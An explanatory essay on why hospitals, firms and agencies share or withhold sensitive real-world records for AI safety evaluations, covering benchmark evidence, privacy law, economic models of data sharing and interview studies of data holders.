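# Incentives for sharing sensitive real-world data for AI safety evaluations

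## Why AI safety evaluations need data that hospitals, firms and agencies hold

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI system behaves acceptably, including whether it causes harm where people will use it. For example, a hospital that plans to let a chatbot sort incoming patients by urgency would want to know how often the chatbot sends home someone who is having a heart attack. The most direct way to find out is to run it on the records of past patients and compare its advice with what happened to those patients. The hospital controls these confidential records, and an outside tester has no general right to see them. Incentives for sharing such data are the rewards, protections, duties and technical safeguards that make an organisation willing to allow the test, or oblige it to do so.

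A data holder is the hospital, firm, agency or research group that controls access to a set of records. Sensitive real-world data are records of actual people or operations whose disclosure could harm the people described or the holder. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays disability benefits, holds old claims and the tribunal rulings that overturned some of its decisions. A tester would need both the claims and the rulings to find out whether an AI adviser turns away people who qualify. A bank holds loan applications and the repayment records of applicants it accepted, which could show whether an AI underwriter rejects good borrowers. OpenAI holds logs of what people type into ChatGPT, which would show how the model answers someone in distress over a long conversation. Testers can't learn this from a one-line prompt.

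The US government has started to treat access to data as a problem in its own right. In March 2026 its AI testing centre, CAISI, signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for computing across organisations. NIST's announcement, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), describes access to real-world or sensitive data as a challenge for researchers, because people increasingly want evaluations to predict how systems will behave in use.

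### What a real record contains that an invented case lacks

Most tests of language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in medicine use exam questions or invented cases. An exam question gives the model the relevant facts in a tidy paragraph and asks it to choose from a few answers. Real patients' charts rarely present the relevant facts so clearly.

For one thing, real requests for medical advice can lack information that test cases supply. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), six leading models gave acceptable advice on urgency in 84.7% of written cases that included objective data and in 72.6% of cases that listed only symptoms. These were different cases, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap, but a test that always includes objective data will probably overstate how well a model performs. Wording also affects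 accuracy. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) retold exam cases as a patient might and found that the accuracy of 12 open models fell by about ten percentage points. The retellings were synthetic and, according to the paper, do not show how any real community speaks. To learn that, a tester needs text written by real patients.

Artificial patient records can also lack the errors and local conventions found in real ones. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested how well models compile a patient's medication list, using 200 artificial patients from a record generator called Synthea. According to the paper's limitations section, Synthea leaves out transcription errors, inconsistent formatting, missing fields and local coding conventions. The paper treats its scores as upper bounds on what the same models would achieve with real hospital data, but the study had no real data to check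 this against.

Realistic synthetic records are harder to generate for unusual patients than for ordinary ones, because generators tend to smooth away the details that make a patient unusual. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) offers some indirect evidence for this. It compared real clinical notes with versions rewritten by language models. The rewritten notes did about as well as the originals on three prediction tasks, but scores dropped by 4 to 10% on assigning diagnosis codes from a list of some 8,000, a task that depends on fine detail.

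Real records also show what happened after a decision. A tester can see whether the patient died in hospital or returned within 30 days, and can score the model's advice against that outcome instead of an expert's opinion. Outcomes need careful interpretation, though, because the record of a patient who was admitted and then recovered does not show what would have happened at home.

Real records do not always produce low scores. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), several models stayed above 90% when asked to find facts in patients' files. Llama-3.1-70B went from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records to 93.8% on the longest. But a Finnish-adapted model, Llama-Poro-2-70B, fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longer records exceeded the amount of text it could take in, a failure that exam questions are too short to reveal.

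### How often testers use real patients, and what they find

Only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real health records, according to a 2025 review in the medical journal JAMA. The review covered more than 500 studies and found that nearly half of them used exam-style questions (Stanford Medicine, 2026). The 5% figure recurs in this literature, including in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), which presents MedHELM, a suite of medical benchmarks from a largely Stanford team. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models.)

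Later counts are higher. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025 and found that 1,048 of them, about 23%, used real patient data. Only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. A review of eye medicine, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, found a similar share, 45 of 187 studies, and could not determine the data source in another 48. The difference between 5% and 23% does not establish a rise over time, because the reviews cover different periods and may define "real patient data" differently. Together, they suggest that between a twentieth and a quarter of published tests used real patient data.

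MedHELM covers 37 benchmarks, 12 of which its team built from health records. The team tested nine models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini. By May 2025, language models had reached about 99% on MedQA, a standard set of exam questions. On MedHELM, the nine models averaged 0.76 to 0.89 (out of 1) on communicating with patients, but only 0.53 to 0.63 on administration, such as billing and referrals.

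DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on medical exams but 44.2 on BRIDGE, a benchmark made from 59 sources of clinical text in nine languages (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025). Mass General Brigham's press release, *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, attributes the 92 and a BRIDGE score of 44.8 to the same model, but the 44.8 is Gemini-2.5-Flash's score. *BRIDGE* covers 95 models, a set that the project's page, from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, dates to 27 October 2025. Both BRIDGE scores are for models that received no worked examples. With five examples in the prompt, the best model, Gemini-1.5-Pro, reached 55.5.

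Merging two models into one is a small error, because their BRIDGE scores are nearly equal, but misreading the 44.8 is a larger one. The figure is an average over 87 tasks with different scoring rules. When the journal version came out in June 2026, Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) wrongly described it as showing that the best model handled fewer than half of the tasks. The top score was 87.6 for judging whether one statement follows from another and 9.9 for mapping text to medical codes. An average of such scores has no natural pass mark, and Wu and colleagues list a validated human baseline as future work. An exam score of 92 and a BRIDGE score of 44 are therefore not on the same scale, but the comparison does show that a model near the top of the exam table can still do very badly at particular jobs that hospitals need done,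 such as medical coding.

Newer models do better on at least some realistic tests. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* describes a later study in which Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing questions and GPT scored 88.0% on open-ended medical conversations. Because those conversations are not patient charts, the results don't show how far the gap on real records has closed. The best general evidence that some gap persists is a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In that study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

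Privacy concerns limited the clinical text available for BRIDGE, so Wu and colleagues had to draw several tasks from overlapping sources. They also left out some newer models, including OpenAI's o3, partly because they could not access them inside computer systems that comply with US health privacy law.

### The case for invented patients

Testers might be able to use synthetic records instead of real ones, which are hard to get, and *Synthetic Hospital* (Park, Chen and Dettmers, 2026) makes the best argument for doing so. It points out that a chart records only what clinicians wrote down, so when a model's answer disagrees with the chart, a tester often cannot tell whether the model reasoned badly or the chart was incomplete. Park, Chen and Dettmers built 1,268 artificial patients from public medical-education material, so every diagnosis has a known source, and anyone may download the records.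 Licensed physicians who tried to tell these records from real ones were right 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. The test is also hard for current models. The best of ten scored 0.73 at reconstructing a patient's list of diagnoses, which matched the average of seven physicians but was well below the best physician's 0.89.

Invented patients are a serious alternative to real ones for testing whether a model can reason across a long record, but a weaker one for testing whether it is safe in a particular place. A physician may find a single record plausible, but that doesn't show that a thousand such records contain the mistakes, gaps and odd cases of a real clinic in the right proportions. Park and colleagues say that their patients differ by design from a real population. Their cases are derived from exam questions, which don't cover local habits such as a clinic routinely leaving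 a field blank. A reasonable tester would use invented patients to screen models cheaply, then test the models that pass on real patients' records before use.

### How evaluation data differ from training data

AI safety evaluations use records to test a model, but people who hold records often understand a request for "data for AI" as a request to train a model on them.

Testing a model may take far fewer records than training one. Stanford Medicine describes medical models that learned from tens of millions of health records. The number needed for a test depends on how precise the result has to be. If a model errs on 20% of cases, a random sample of 1,000 estimates that rate to within about 2.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Rare harms take more cases to detect. When testers see no failures in *n* cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as roughly 3/*n*. So 300 cases without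 a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

Each of those records needs an answer that people trust, and producing these answers accounts for much of the cost. The MedHELM preprint (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports that some reference answers in one dataset relied on facts from the patient's chart that the model had never received. Someone had to find these flawed items, although removing them did not change the ranking of models. Expert judgement is also imperfect. When clinicians rated the same model outputs, their agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

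Test data also become less useful once a model's developer has seen them. A model trained on the questions may score higher than it would on new ones, a problem called contamination. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends keeping questions or answers private. MedHELM's team withholds 14 of its datasets to prevent contamination and protect privacy. Outsiders submit a model, and the team runs it in its own secure environment and releases only the scores. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, opened a similar voluntary programme that uses data developers do not see beforehand. However, a research group that keeps a test set private gets much less recognition than one that publishes a dataset and collects citations for years.

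The last difference is that preparing evaluation data can expose the holder's mistakes. This may matter most to a hospital's lawyers. To score a model on old cases, someone has to establish the right answers, which will sometimes differ from the hospital's. A set of a thousand carefully checked diagnoses therefore also shows which ones the hospital got wrong. The benefits agency's file of wrongly refused claims likewise records the agency's errors. Training data can embarrass a holder too, but training does not require anyone to mark the mistakes in it.

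### The rules on privacy

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main law for medical records. It applies to health providers, insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. These organisations may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and running the organisation, but for research they generally need each patient's written authorisation or a waiver from a review board. A hospital that checks a tool for its own use can often count this as part of running the hospital, but an outside evaluator who wants to publish usually cannot. HIPAA does not cover most banks, benefits offices or chatbot companies, which are subject to other laws.

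The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about any identifiable person in any sector. It puts health data in a special category that organisations may process only under an exception, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

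HIPAA and the GDPR both restrict records less when they no longer point to a person. De-identification means removing or altering details so that records are hard to link to anyone. Under HIPAA, the holder can either remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates, or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The GDPR is stricter. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the records are still personal data for that hospital. Free text is hard to de-identify under either law, because a note that mentions a rare disease and the patient's job may identify someone without containing any listed identifier. More thorough de-identification also removes more of the detail that makes records useful for testing.

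Many holders combine de-identification with controlled access, releasing data only to approved applicants, for approved purposes and under conditions. The applicant signs a data use agreement, a contract that states what the recipient may do with the data and who is liable for misuse. Park and colleagues note that most benchmarks built on real patient records are available only under such arrangements. A stricter version is the secure research environment, a controlled computer system where approved users can analyse data but not remove it.

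### Five levers

Data holders are reluctant to share partly because of privacy law, but they also cite cost, competition and fear of blame. Other fields have tried five measures that might persuade them to share.

Credit for sharing includes authorship, citations, a badge on a paper and a stronger case for promotion. Financial incentives include grants, fees and reimbursement for preparing records. Both make sharing more attractive, but they may reach different people. A citation rewards a researcher, for example, but a legal department may decide whether to share the data.

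Liability rules determine who pays or is punished if data leak or reveal a fault. They can reassure a data holder by capping damages or by granting legal privilege, which keeps specified information out of court proceedings. Legal duties require the holder to share and, at least in principle, penalise refusal. They can come from a statute, or from a funder or regulator with the power to set conditions.

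Privacy technology changes what the data holder has to give up. Federated evaluation, for example, sends the model to each holder and returns only the scores. Secure enclaves keep data in a hardware-isolated area of a computer that the machine's operator cannot read. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one record.

Judging any of the five requires separating declared availability from verified availability. Availability is declared when a holder or author says that others can obtain the data, and verified when someone else has obtained and opened them. For example, a hospital that signs a pledge to support AI testing has declared availability, but no test has resulted if the first evaluator to apply is still waiting for a signature a year later.

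## What economic theory says about withholding data

A hospital that turns an evaluator away may have weighed the costs and benefits correctly from its own point of view. In the simplest economic account, a data holder shares when:

benefit + reward > preparation cost + expected loss from a breach or lawsuit + competitive or reputational loss

The benefit is what the data holder gains from the test, such as learning whether a chatbot suits its patients. The reward is anything others give the holder for sharing, such as money or credit. The expected loss is the probability of a breach or lawsuit multiplied by the loss it would cause.

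In an invented example, an evaluator asks a hospital for old emergency records to test a triage chatbot. The hospital values the results at $30,000, but preparing the records would take $60,000 of staff time. Its lawyers estimate a 0.5% chance of a breach that would cost $10 million, for an expected loss of $50,000. Managers also expect $20,000 of reputational damage, because the test will expose some wrong diagnoses. The hospital would lose $100,000 on balance, so it refuses.

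| | At first | With safer access | With safer access and a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Reward | $0 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Preparation | −$60,000 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| Expected breach loss | −$50,000 | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Reputational loss | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Net | −$100,000 | −$55,000 | $5,000 |

Safer access here means cutting the breach risk to 0.05%, perhaps by testing the chatbot on the hospital's own computers. Neither safer access nor the grant is enough by itself, and the grant alone would leave the hospital $40,000 short. Studying either measure separately at this hospital would show no effect, even though the two together change its decision.

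The five levers change different parts of the sum. Credit and money raise the reward. A statute that caps damages lowers the cost of a lawsuit, and legal privilege makes a suit over old mistakes harder to win. Privacy technology lowers the chance of a breach, though it may add to the preparation cost. A legal duty to share penalizes refusal. If the hospital were certain to pay more than $100,000 for refusing, it would share even on the terms in the first column.

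The calculation treats the hospital as a single decision-maker, but the research team may enjoy the benefit while the legal department answers for the losses. It also treats a small chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a bill for $50,000, but a hospital that would go bankrupt from such a loss has good reason to consider the risk worse than the bill. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that firms unable to pass their risks on to others will avoid ventures that are worthwhile on average. Insurance helps, but Arrow also warned that it weakens the motive to prevent losses, just as fire insurance can make owners careless. A hospital fully insured against breaches has less reason to guard its records, so a sensible scheme would leave it with part of the loss.

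### Why the benefit to everyone else does not count

Suppose 40 other hospitals are considering the same chatbot, and each would avoid $10,000 of harm if it knew the test results. The test would be worth $400,000 to them and would cost the first hospital $100,000. The first hospital still refuses, because it doesn't count the $400,000 benefit to the others.

The gap can be large because data are non-rival, meaning one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) gives the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer. Each hospital could train it on images of its own patients, but software trained on images from the whole country could help doctors everywhere. Each hospital may gain too little from selling its images for this to happen, either because the law restricts sales or because the hospital fears helping a competitor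 displace it.

Jones and Tonetti's remedy is to let consumers own their data. In their model, consumers weigh privacy against payment and sell their data to many buyers, and the result is close to the best possible under a broad range of assumptions. But the model leaves out some harms that matter for medical records, such as an insurer refusing to cover people whose data reveal a health risk.

Non-rivalry is also weaker for test data than for training data because of contamination, which makes records less useful for evaluating a model once it has trained on them. A holder therefore has a legitimate reason, unrelated to competition, to keep developers from seeing its records, though it can still test many models on them in private.

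The 40 hospitals could cover the first hospital's loss by paying a little over $2,500 each, but each would rather free-ride, letting the others pay and then reading the results. Most of the recent theory on this problem concerns federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) cites earlier work showing that almost nobody contributes data if everyone gets the finished model regardless.

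Free riders can also pretend to take part. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025) describes participants who send back the shared model unchanged, or with a little noise added, as if they had trained it on their own data. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that when holders have different kinds of data, some may free-ride while others overspend. It also proves that finding the cheapest adequate set of contributions is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows.

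### Buying data that nobody has inspected

An evaluator who is willing to pay still has to decide how much to offer for data. Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't know what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have acquired it for nothing. Buyers may therefore offer what such information is worth on average.

When buyers can't judge the quality of data, the best data can disappear from the market. Suppose half of all hospital record sets are worth $100,000 to an evaluator and half are worth $20,000, but the evaluator can't tell which is which. It offers the average, $60,000. A hospital with carefully checked records that cost $80,000 to prepare will decline, so the hospitals that accept will tend to be those with poor records. Once the evaluator realises this, it lowers its price. Economists call this the lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car.

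Fuentes, Xu and Chen, in *Dataset-to-Dataset Evaluation Before (and Without) Sharing Data*, offer a partial solution. Two hospitals encrypt their records and jointly train a simple classifier to tell one hospital's patients from the other's. The hospitals see only the final score, which shows how easily the classifier separates the two groups. If it separates them poorly, the datasets are similar and may be worth combining. Hospitals have reason to check before sharing, because in intensive care records from 12 hospitals, 10 hospitals had at least one potential partner whose data would have made their predictions of patient deaths worse.

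The encrypted scores closely matched those from an unencrypted version, with a correlation above 90%. But their correlation with the actual change in accuracy was only −0.18, negative because a high score means that the datasets differ. So the method protects privacy well but gives a buyer only a rough idea of the data's value. It also assumes that both hospitals supply genuine data. A safety evaluator might even prefer data with a high score, since patients unlike those in existing tests may be the most likely to reveal a new failure.

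### When silence should give a holder away

Buyers who can't inspect the data might still learn something from a seller's refusal to disclose it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that sellers can have reason to disclose what they know even when no law requires it. In the paper's example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may leave a box unlabelled but may not lie. If a label promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number.

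Paul Milgrom reached the same conclusion independently in 1981. Economists call this process unravelling. The best sellers disclose, which makes the next best look bad until they disclose too, and so on down to the worst. By this logic, the hospital with the fewest wrong diagnoses would open its records to evaluators, the others would follow, and any that still refused would in effect be admitting to poor care.

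The argument that buyers will assume the worst about a silent seller depends on disclosure being free and easy to verify, and sharing medical records is neither. It also depends on buyers knowing that the seller has the information. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. A silent firm may be hiding bad news or may never have looked, so customers don't assume the worst.

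An invented example shows how much this protects a hospital with a high rate of misdiagnosis. Suppose that hospitals' rates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, that half of the hospitals have audited their records, and that the public can't tell which half. Each hospital wants the public to believe that its rate is as low as possible. Audited hospitals with rates below about 11.7% will publish them. Those with higher rates will keep quiet, because the public will assume that a silent hospital has the average rate for silent hospitals, which is also about 11.7%. If nine in ten hospitals have audited, the cut-off rises to about 15.2%. It approaches 20%, where every audited hospital publishes, only as auditing becomes universal.

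In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms do less testing when the law forces them to publish what they know, because they can't hide bad results. Voluntary disclosure leads to more testing but lets firms conceal what they find, so either rule can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger. Applied to hospitals, a duty to hand over audited diagnoses could discourage audits. A duty to give an outside auditor access to the raw records would avoid this problem, because it would apply whether or not the hospital had done its own audit.

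Competition can also prevent unravelling, even when disclosure costs nothing. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, modelled two firms whose products differ in quality and in other features that customers care about. If a good firm proves its quality, customers may see the two products as closer substitutes. The firms then compete harder on price, and both can end up with lower profits. Hotz and Xiao also observe that industries lobby against disclosure rules, which they would have little reason to do if most firms gained from disclosing. In one of their examples, a national hospital association opposed a proposal in 2000 to make hospitals report fatal and other serious medical errors.

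Finally, people may not be suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which players with private information revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the players on the other side trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Hospitals' refusals to share test data probably attract even less suspicion, since privacy is a respectable reason to refuse. A benefits agency has little to fear from suspicion, because its claimants can't take their claims elsewhere.

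### Dividing a reward among several hospitals

A good evaluation often needs records from several holders, and someone has to decide what each contribution is worth. The standard measure is the Shapley value, which is the average value a holder's records add when that holder joins, taken across every order in which the holders could join.

Suppose hospital A has records of patient groups 1 and 2, hospital B has only group 2, and hospital C has only group 3. Each group covered is worth one point.

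| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The shares add up to the three points available. A and B split the point for group 2 because both cover it, and C gets the whole point for group 3 even if C has very few patients. Paying by the number of records would not account for which groups each one covers.

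The method has weaknesses even in this small example. If B registers a copy of its records under another name, three participants cover group 2 and each gets a third of a point. B's combined share rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, at A's expense. B might also do better by selling outside the scheme, since its records would be worth a full point to a buyer with no other records.

Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, rule out that last problem by assuming that combined data from two groups of holders are always worth at least the sum of their separate values. Overlapping records like A's and B's break this assumption. They mainly want to reward hospitals that join early, because those hospitals take more risk and encourage others to follow. Dividing each hospital's share by the time it waited can leave a latecomer with less than its data were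 worth alone, so they treat each period as a separate collaboration and add up the rewards. The scheme depends on a trusted mediator and doesn't check whether the data are genuine.

Alkarmi and colleagues find two further faults in Shapley payments. The average includes small coalitions, where data are scarce and each record adds more, so the payments encourage holders to keep contributing after the cost of more data exceeds its benefit to the group. And when holders' data differ, some may do better by training alone, even though their data would help others. They study an alternative that reimburses each holder's costs and charges it according to what it gains from the others. This maximises the total benefit, but what a holder receives no longer matches what it contributed.

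Those results rest on assumptions that hospitals often won't meet. The main model assumes that one participant's data never make another's model worse, but Fuentes and colleagues found that this kind of harm happens readily in intensive care. It also assumes that costs rise in proportion to the number of records, although a legal review may cost much the same for 100 records as for 10,000. Finally, it counts a better model as part of each participant's payoff, but a hospital that supplies test data may not get one.

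### What a test set is worth

Most methods for valuing data measure how much it improves a model. *SecDVA* (2026) defines the value of a dataset as its contribution to a model's performance on a benchmark. This definition does not assign a value to the benchmark itself. *LAVA* (2023) does not require choosing a learning algorithm first, but it still values training data by the performance that data makes possible on a separate validation set.

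In its current form, a method of this kind can't price a safety test, because records that expose a dangerous failure don't make the model more accurate until someone uses them to fix it. Under one of Chen and colleagues' conditions, a party whose data never improve the model gets nothing, so a hospital could go unrewarded even if its records had kept an unsafe chatbot out of use.

*FedMark-FM* (Tran-Truong, Le and Nguyen, 2026) comes closer by proposing a market that counts safety and robustness as well as accuracy, with weights set by contract. In its example, a hospital has a small but unique collection of documents, a vendor has a large and repetitive one, a cheat copies the hospital's, and a laboratory supplies safety tests that improve compliance but not ordinary performance. The market discounts the copies and pays the laboratory. In experiments that included a participant planting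 malicious instructions, the market chose no cheats and produced accuracy 7.5 to 8.1 percentage points higher than three other ways of valuing contributions did. The paper leaves a clinical trial of the system to future work. Because the formula rewards improvements in safety, a test that finds a fault nobody repairs would seem to earn nothing.

It makes sense to value a test by the decisions it changes. Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of being unsafe. It would bring a hospital $200,000 if safe and cost the hospital $1 million if unsafe. Without a test, the hospital would adopt the chatbot, for an expected gain of $80,000. A perfect test would let the hospital reject the chatbot if it is unsafe, which raises the expected gain to $180,000. The test is therefore worth $100,000 before the hospital knows the result, even though there is a 90% chance that it will find nothing wrong.

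If the chance of danger were 30%, the hospital would not adopt an untested chatbot. A perfect test would then be worth $140,000, and all of that value would come from the cases in which the chatbot passes. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, information about risk is likewise valuable both when it deters people from using a dangerous product and when it reassures them about a safe one. So the price of even a safety test shouldn't depend only on the failures it finds. Paying per failure would also tempt data holders to submit bizarre or wrongly labelled cases, which an AI model can fail without being unsafe.

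Privacy protection makes it even harder to measure what each record contributes. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) explains that differential privacy is designed to hide the effect of adding or removing a single example, which is the effect valuation methods are designed to detect. This conflict is likely to be worst for rare failures, where one unusual patient may account for most of a test set's value.

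An evaluator could avoid these calculations by paying the data holder a flat fee for preparing the records and running the test. The fee would not depend on the model's score, so the holder would have no reason to want a particular result. But a flat fee brings back Arrow's problem, because a hospital with carelessly kept records would be paid as much as one that had checked every diagnosis.

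## Interviews and case reports on why data holders refuse

Researchers have seldom asked the people who run hospitals, firms and agencies why they turn evaluators away. *A systematic literature review of researchers’ and healthcare professionals’ attitudes* covers 18 articles on how professionals view the reuse of health data. Sixteen dealt with researchers and health workers, and only one focused on data custodians, the people who look after the records.

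Several teams have since interviewed people closer to decisions about sharing data. Almost all asked about sharing for research or AI development, so their findings apply only partly to safety evaluation, which may need fewer records but is more likely to expose the holder's mistakes.

### Motivation and capability

The most comprehensive of these studies, from Stanford University, is *Organizational Factors in Clinical Data Sharing for Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Youssef, Ng and colleagues, 2023). It draws on interviews with 27 leaders of 18 organisations, held between August 2022 and January 2023. Ten of the leaders worked in academic medical centres, seven for government bodies that fund or oversee data sharing, eight for non-profits and two for private companies. All but three were in the United States.

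The team used the answers to build a simple framework in which an organisation needs both motivation and capability before it will share. Motivation is how well sharing fits the organisation's mission and priorities, and capability covers the computer systems, money, staff and rules that sharing requires. A hospital can be keen to share and still have nobody who can prepare the records. One government data expert called organising data from dozens of sites "a huge effort". Another said that every variable taken from a patient's file needs someone who knows the clinical background, or the dataset could misrepresent what happened to the patient. In a safety evaluation, such an error could make a safe model look dangerous or hide a dangerous model's mistakes.

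The framework helps explain why an incentive might work at one hospital and fail at another. A promise of authorship may persuade a reluctant head of department, but it doesn't help a hospital that can't afford a data engineer.

Privacy was the leaders' main worry, and most considered it a substantial barrier because a breach could make the organisation liable and damage its reputation. A compliance officer at an academic centre described contracts between sponsors and institutions, federal oversight, and fines for breaking the rules. Academic centres tended to de-identify records particularly conservatively, which takes money and labour. Fear of a breach therefore raises the cost of preparing data, although a simple cost-benefit calculation treats the two separately. Private companies seemed less averse to risk, but that finding is based on two interviews. Youssef and colleagues do not report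 how many of the 27 leaders raised each concern, so the ranking depends on the team's reading of the transcripts.

When asked what would change an organisation's mind, the leaders named money and reputation. Government grants could bring in academic centres that would otherwise stay out. One leader complained that telling an organisation to "believe in public good" doesn't cover its specific costs. A privacy expert thought that some institutions share because their peers do and they fear missing important research. Others stressed the value of an internal champion who wants the project to happen and will push it through the bureaucracy. These are informed opinions, and the study did not test them by offering grants.

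Most of the study's participants also came from organisations that already shared data. The team approached 78 people at 52 organisations, and about a third took part. Response was low among private data brokers and integrated health systems, which combine hospitals and other services. Organisations that refuse every request have little reason to spend an hour explaining their refusals to researchers who favour sharing, and their reasons may differ from those in the study.

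### Hospitals that share widely and explain little

Many American hospitals do share data, often without telling the public much about it. Jackson, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Dimensions of Clinical Data Sharing by U.S. Health Care Organizations*, interviewed and surveyed 24 informatics leaders, who manage clinical data systems, from 22 organisations. These organisations shared data with many kinds of recipient, and some sold it for corporate research or contracted with aggregators that could resell it. Procedures for approving requests varied widely, and policies were hard to find.

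Kaplan told Kusterbeck, writing for the publisher Relias Media, that some of the leaders interviewed didn't know what their organisation's data-sharing policy was, or whether it had one, even though they were responsible for sharing arrangements. An evaluator who writes to such a hospital may wait months because nobody there knows who has the authority to agree, and from outside the delay is hard to distinguish from a refusal.

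Jackson told Kusterbeck that ethics boards scrutinise data sharing for academic research much more closely than other data sharing. A hospital can sell de-identified records to a drug company, or give its records software supplier extensive access to local data, without any formal ethics review. One interviewee's board examined every outside request, but boards rarely see requests that aren't submitted as research. So a university team that wants to check whether a chatbot is dangerous could face a stricter review than the company building it.

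The hospitals were also slow to respond to a large change in legal risk. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which made some reproductive health records potential evidence of a crime. Jackson and colleagues found that organisations had not changed their sharing practices in the following year. This doesn't fit well with the economic model of a hospital that weighs each risk before deciding. Many of these organisations probably decide more requests by habit and old contracts than by weighing risks.

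### What the records might reveal

German interviewees spoke more openly about embarrassment. *Benefits and risks of health data reuse for healthcare providers* (Stark, Schorr and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts, held between May and August 2023. Six represented hospitals and other providers, six were scientists, and the rest were data protection officers, patient representatives and members of the bodies that run Germany's health system.

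A provider's representative said that many physicians fear that research will uncover "things... that they aren't doing well". The interviewees meant treatment errors, unnecessary or missing treatment, departures from medical guidelines, and fraud. If these were exposed, a hospital could lose its reputation, then patients, and then income. Exposure could also lead to rules that take work away from hospitals. The same representative gave the example of research showing that hospitals that rarely perform an operation should stop performing it, which benefits patients but comes as a shock to those hospitals.

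Providers also fear wrong accusations. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will look worse than its neighbours if the analyst fails to adjust for how ill those patients were. The interviewees thought that hospitals should accept accurate bad news when the public benefits, but that someone should protect them from misleading results. An AI evaluator could address the fear of wrong accusations by letting the hospital check the reference answers before publication, though this would not help a hospital that fears an accurate result.

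Interviewees also mentioned the legal risks that a recipient might pass data on without permission, leaving the hospital liable for having released them, and that an analysis might uncover an offence. But there is only weak evidence that hospitals refuse to share data because a test's results could be used in a lawsuit. The interviewees mostly described other people's fears, and none of the interview studies counted refusals made for this reason. Legal privilege may not reassure hospitals much, because they doubt how far it would protect them.

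Fear of exposure is also the reason for refusing data that a hospital is least likely to admit. At German university hospitals, committees that include the hospital's management decide on requests for data. Their national policy lists criteria such as the scientific quality of a request and the applicant's expertise, but not risks to the hospital. Stark and colleagues say that nobody knows how much those risks affect decisions. A manager worried about a scandal could cite weak methods when rejecting a proposal and not mention the worry.

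The German sample probably leans towards openness, because most interviewees had links to projects that promote data sharing. To correct for this, the researchers asked them to recommend more critical colleagues, but that added only two people. Hospital managers without links to such projects may be less willing to accept bad publicity for the common good.

### Unclear law and limits on purpose

Data holders that don't know what the law allows can avoid blame by refusing to share. This was a prominent theme in *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Kaushik, Barcellona et al., 2025), which reports interviews with 15 people in Thailand between December 2022 and February 2023. Interviewees said that no law would protect a hospital that released a patient's data by mistake. Doctors might even reject a patient's own request to send records to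 another hospital. A policy maker said that people "stopped sharing data altogether" when Thailand's Personal Data Protection Act came into force, and attributed this to a misunderstanding of the Act.

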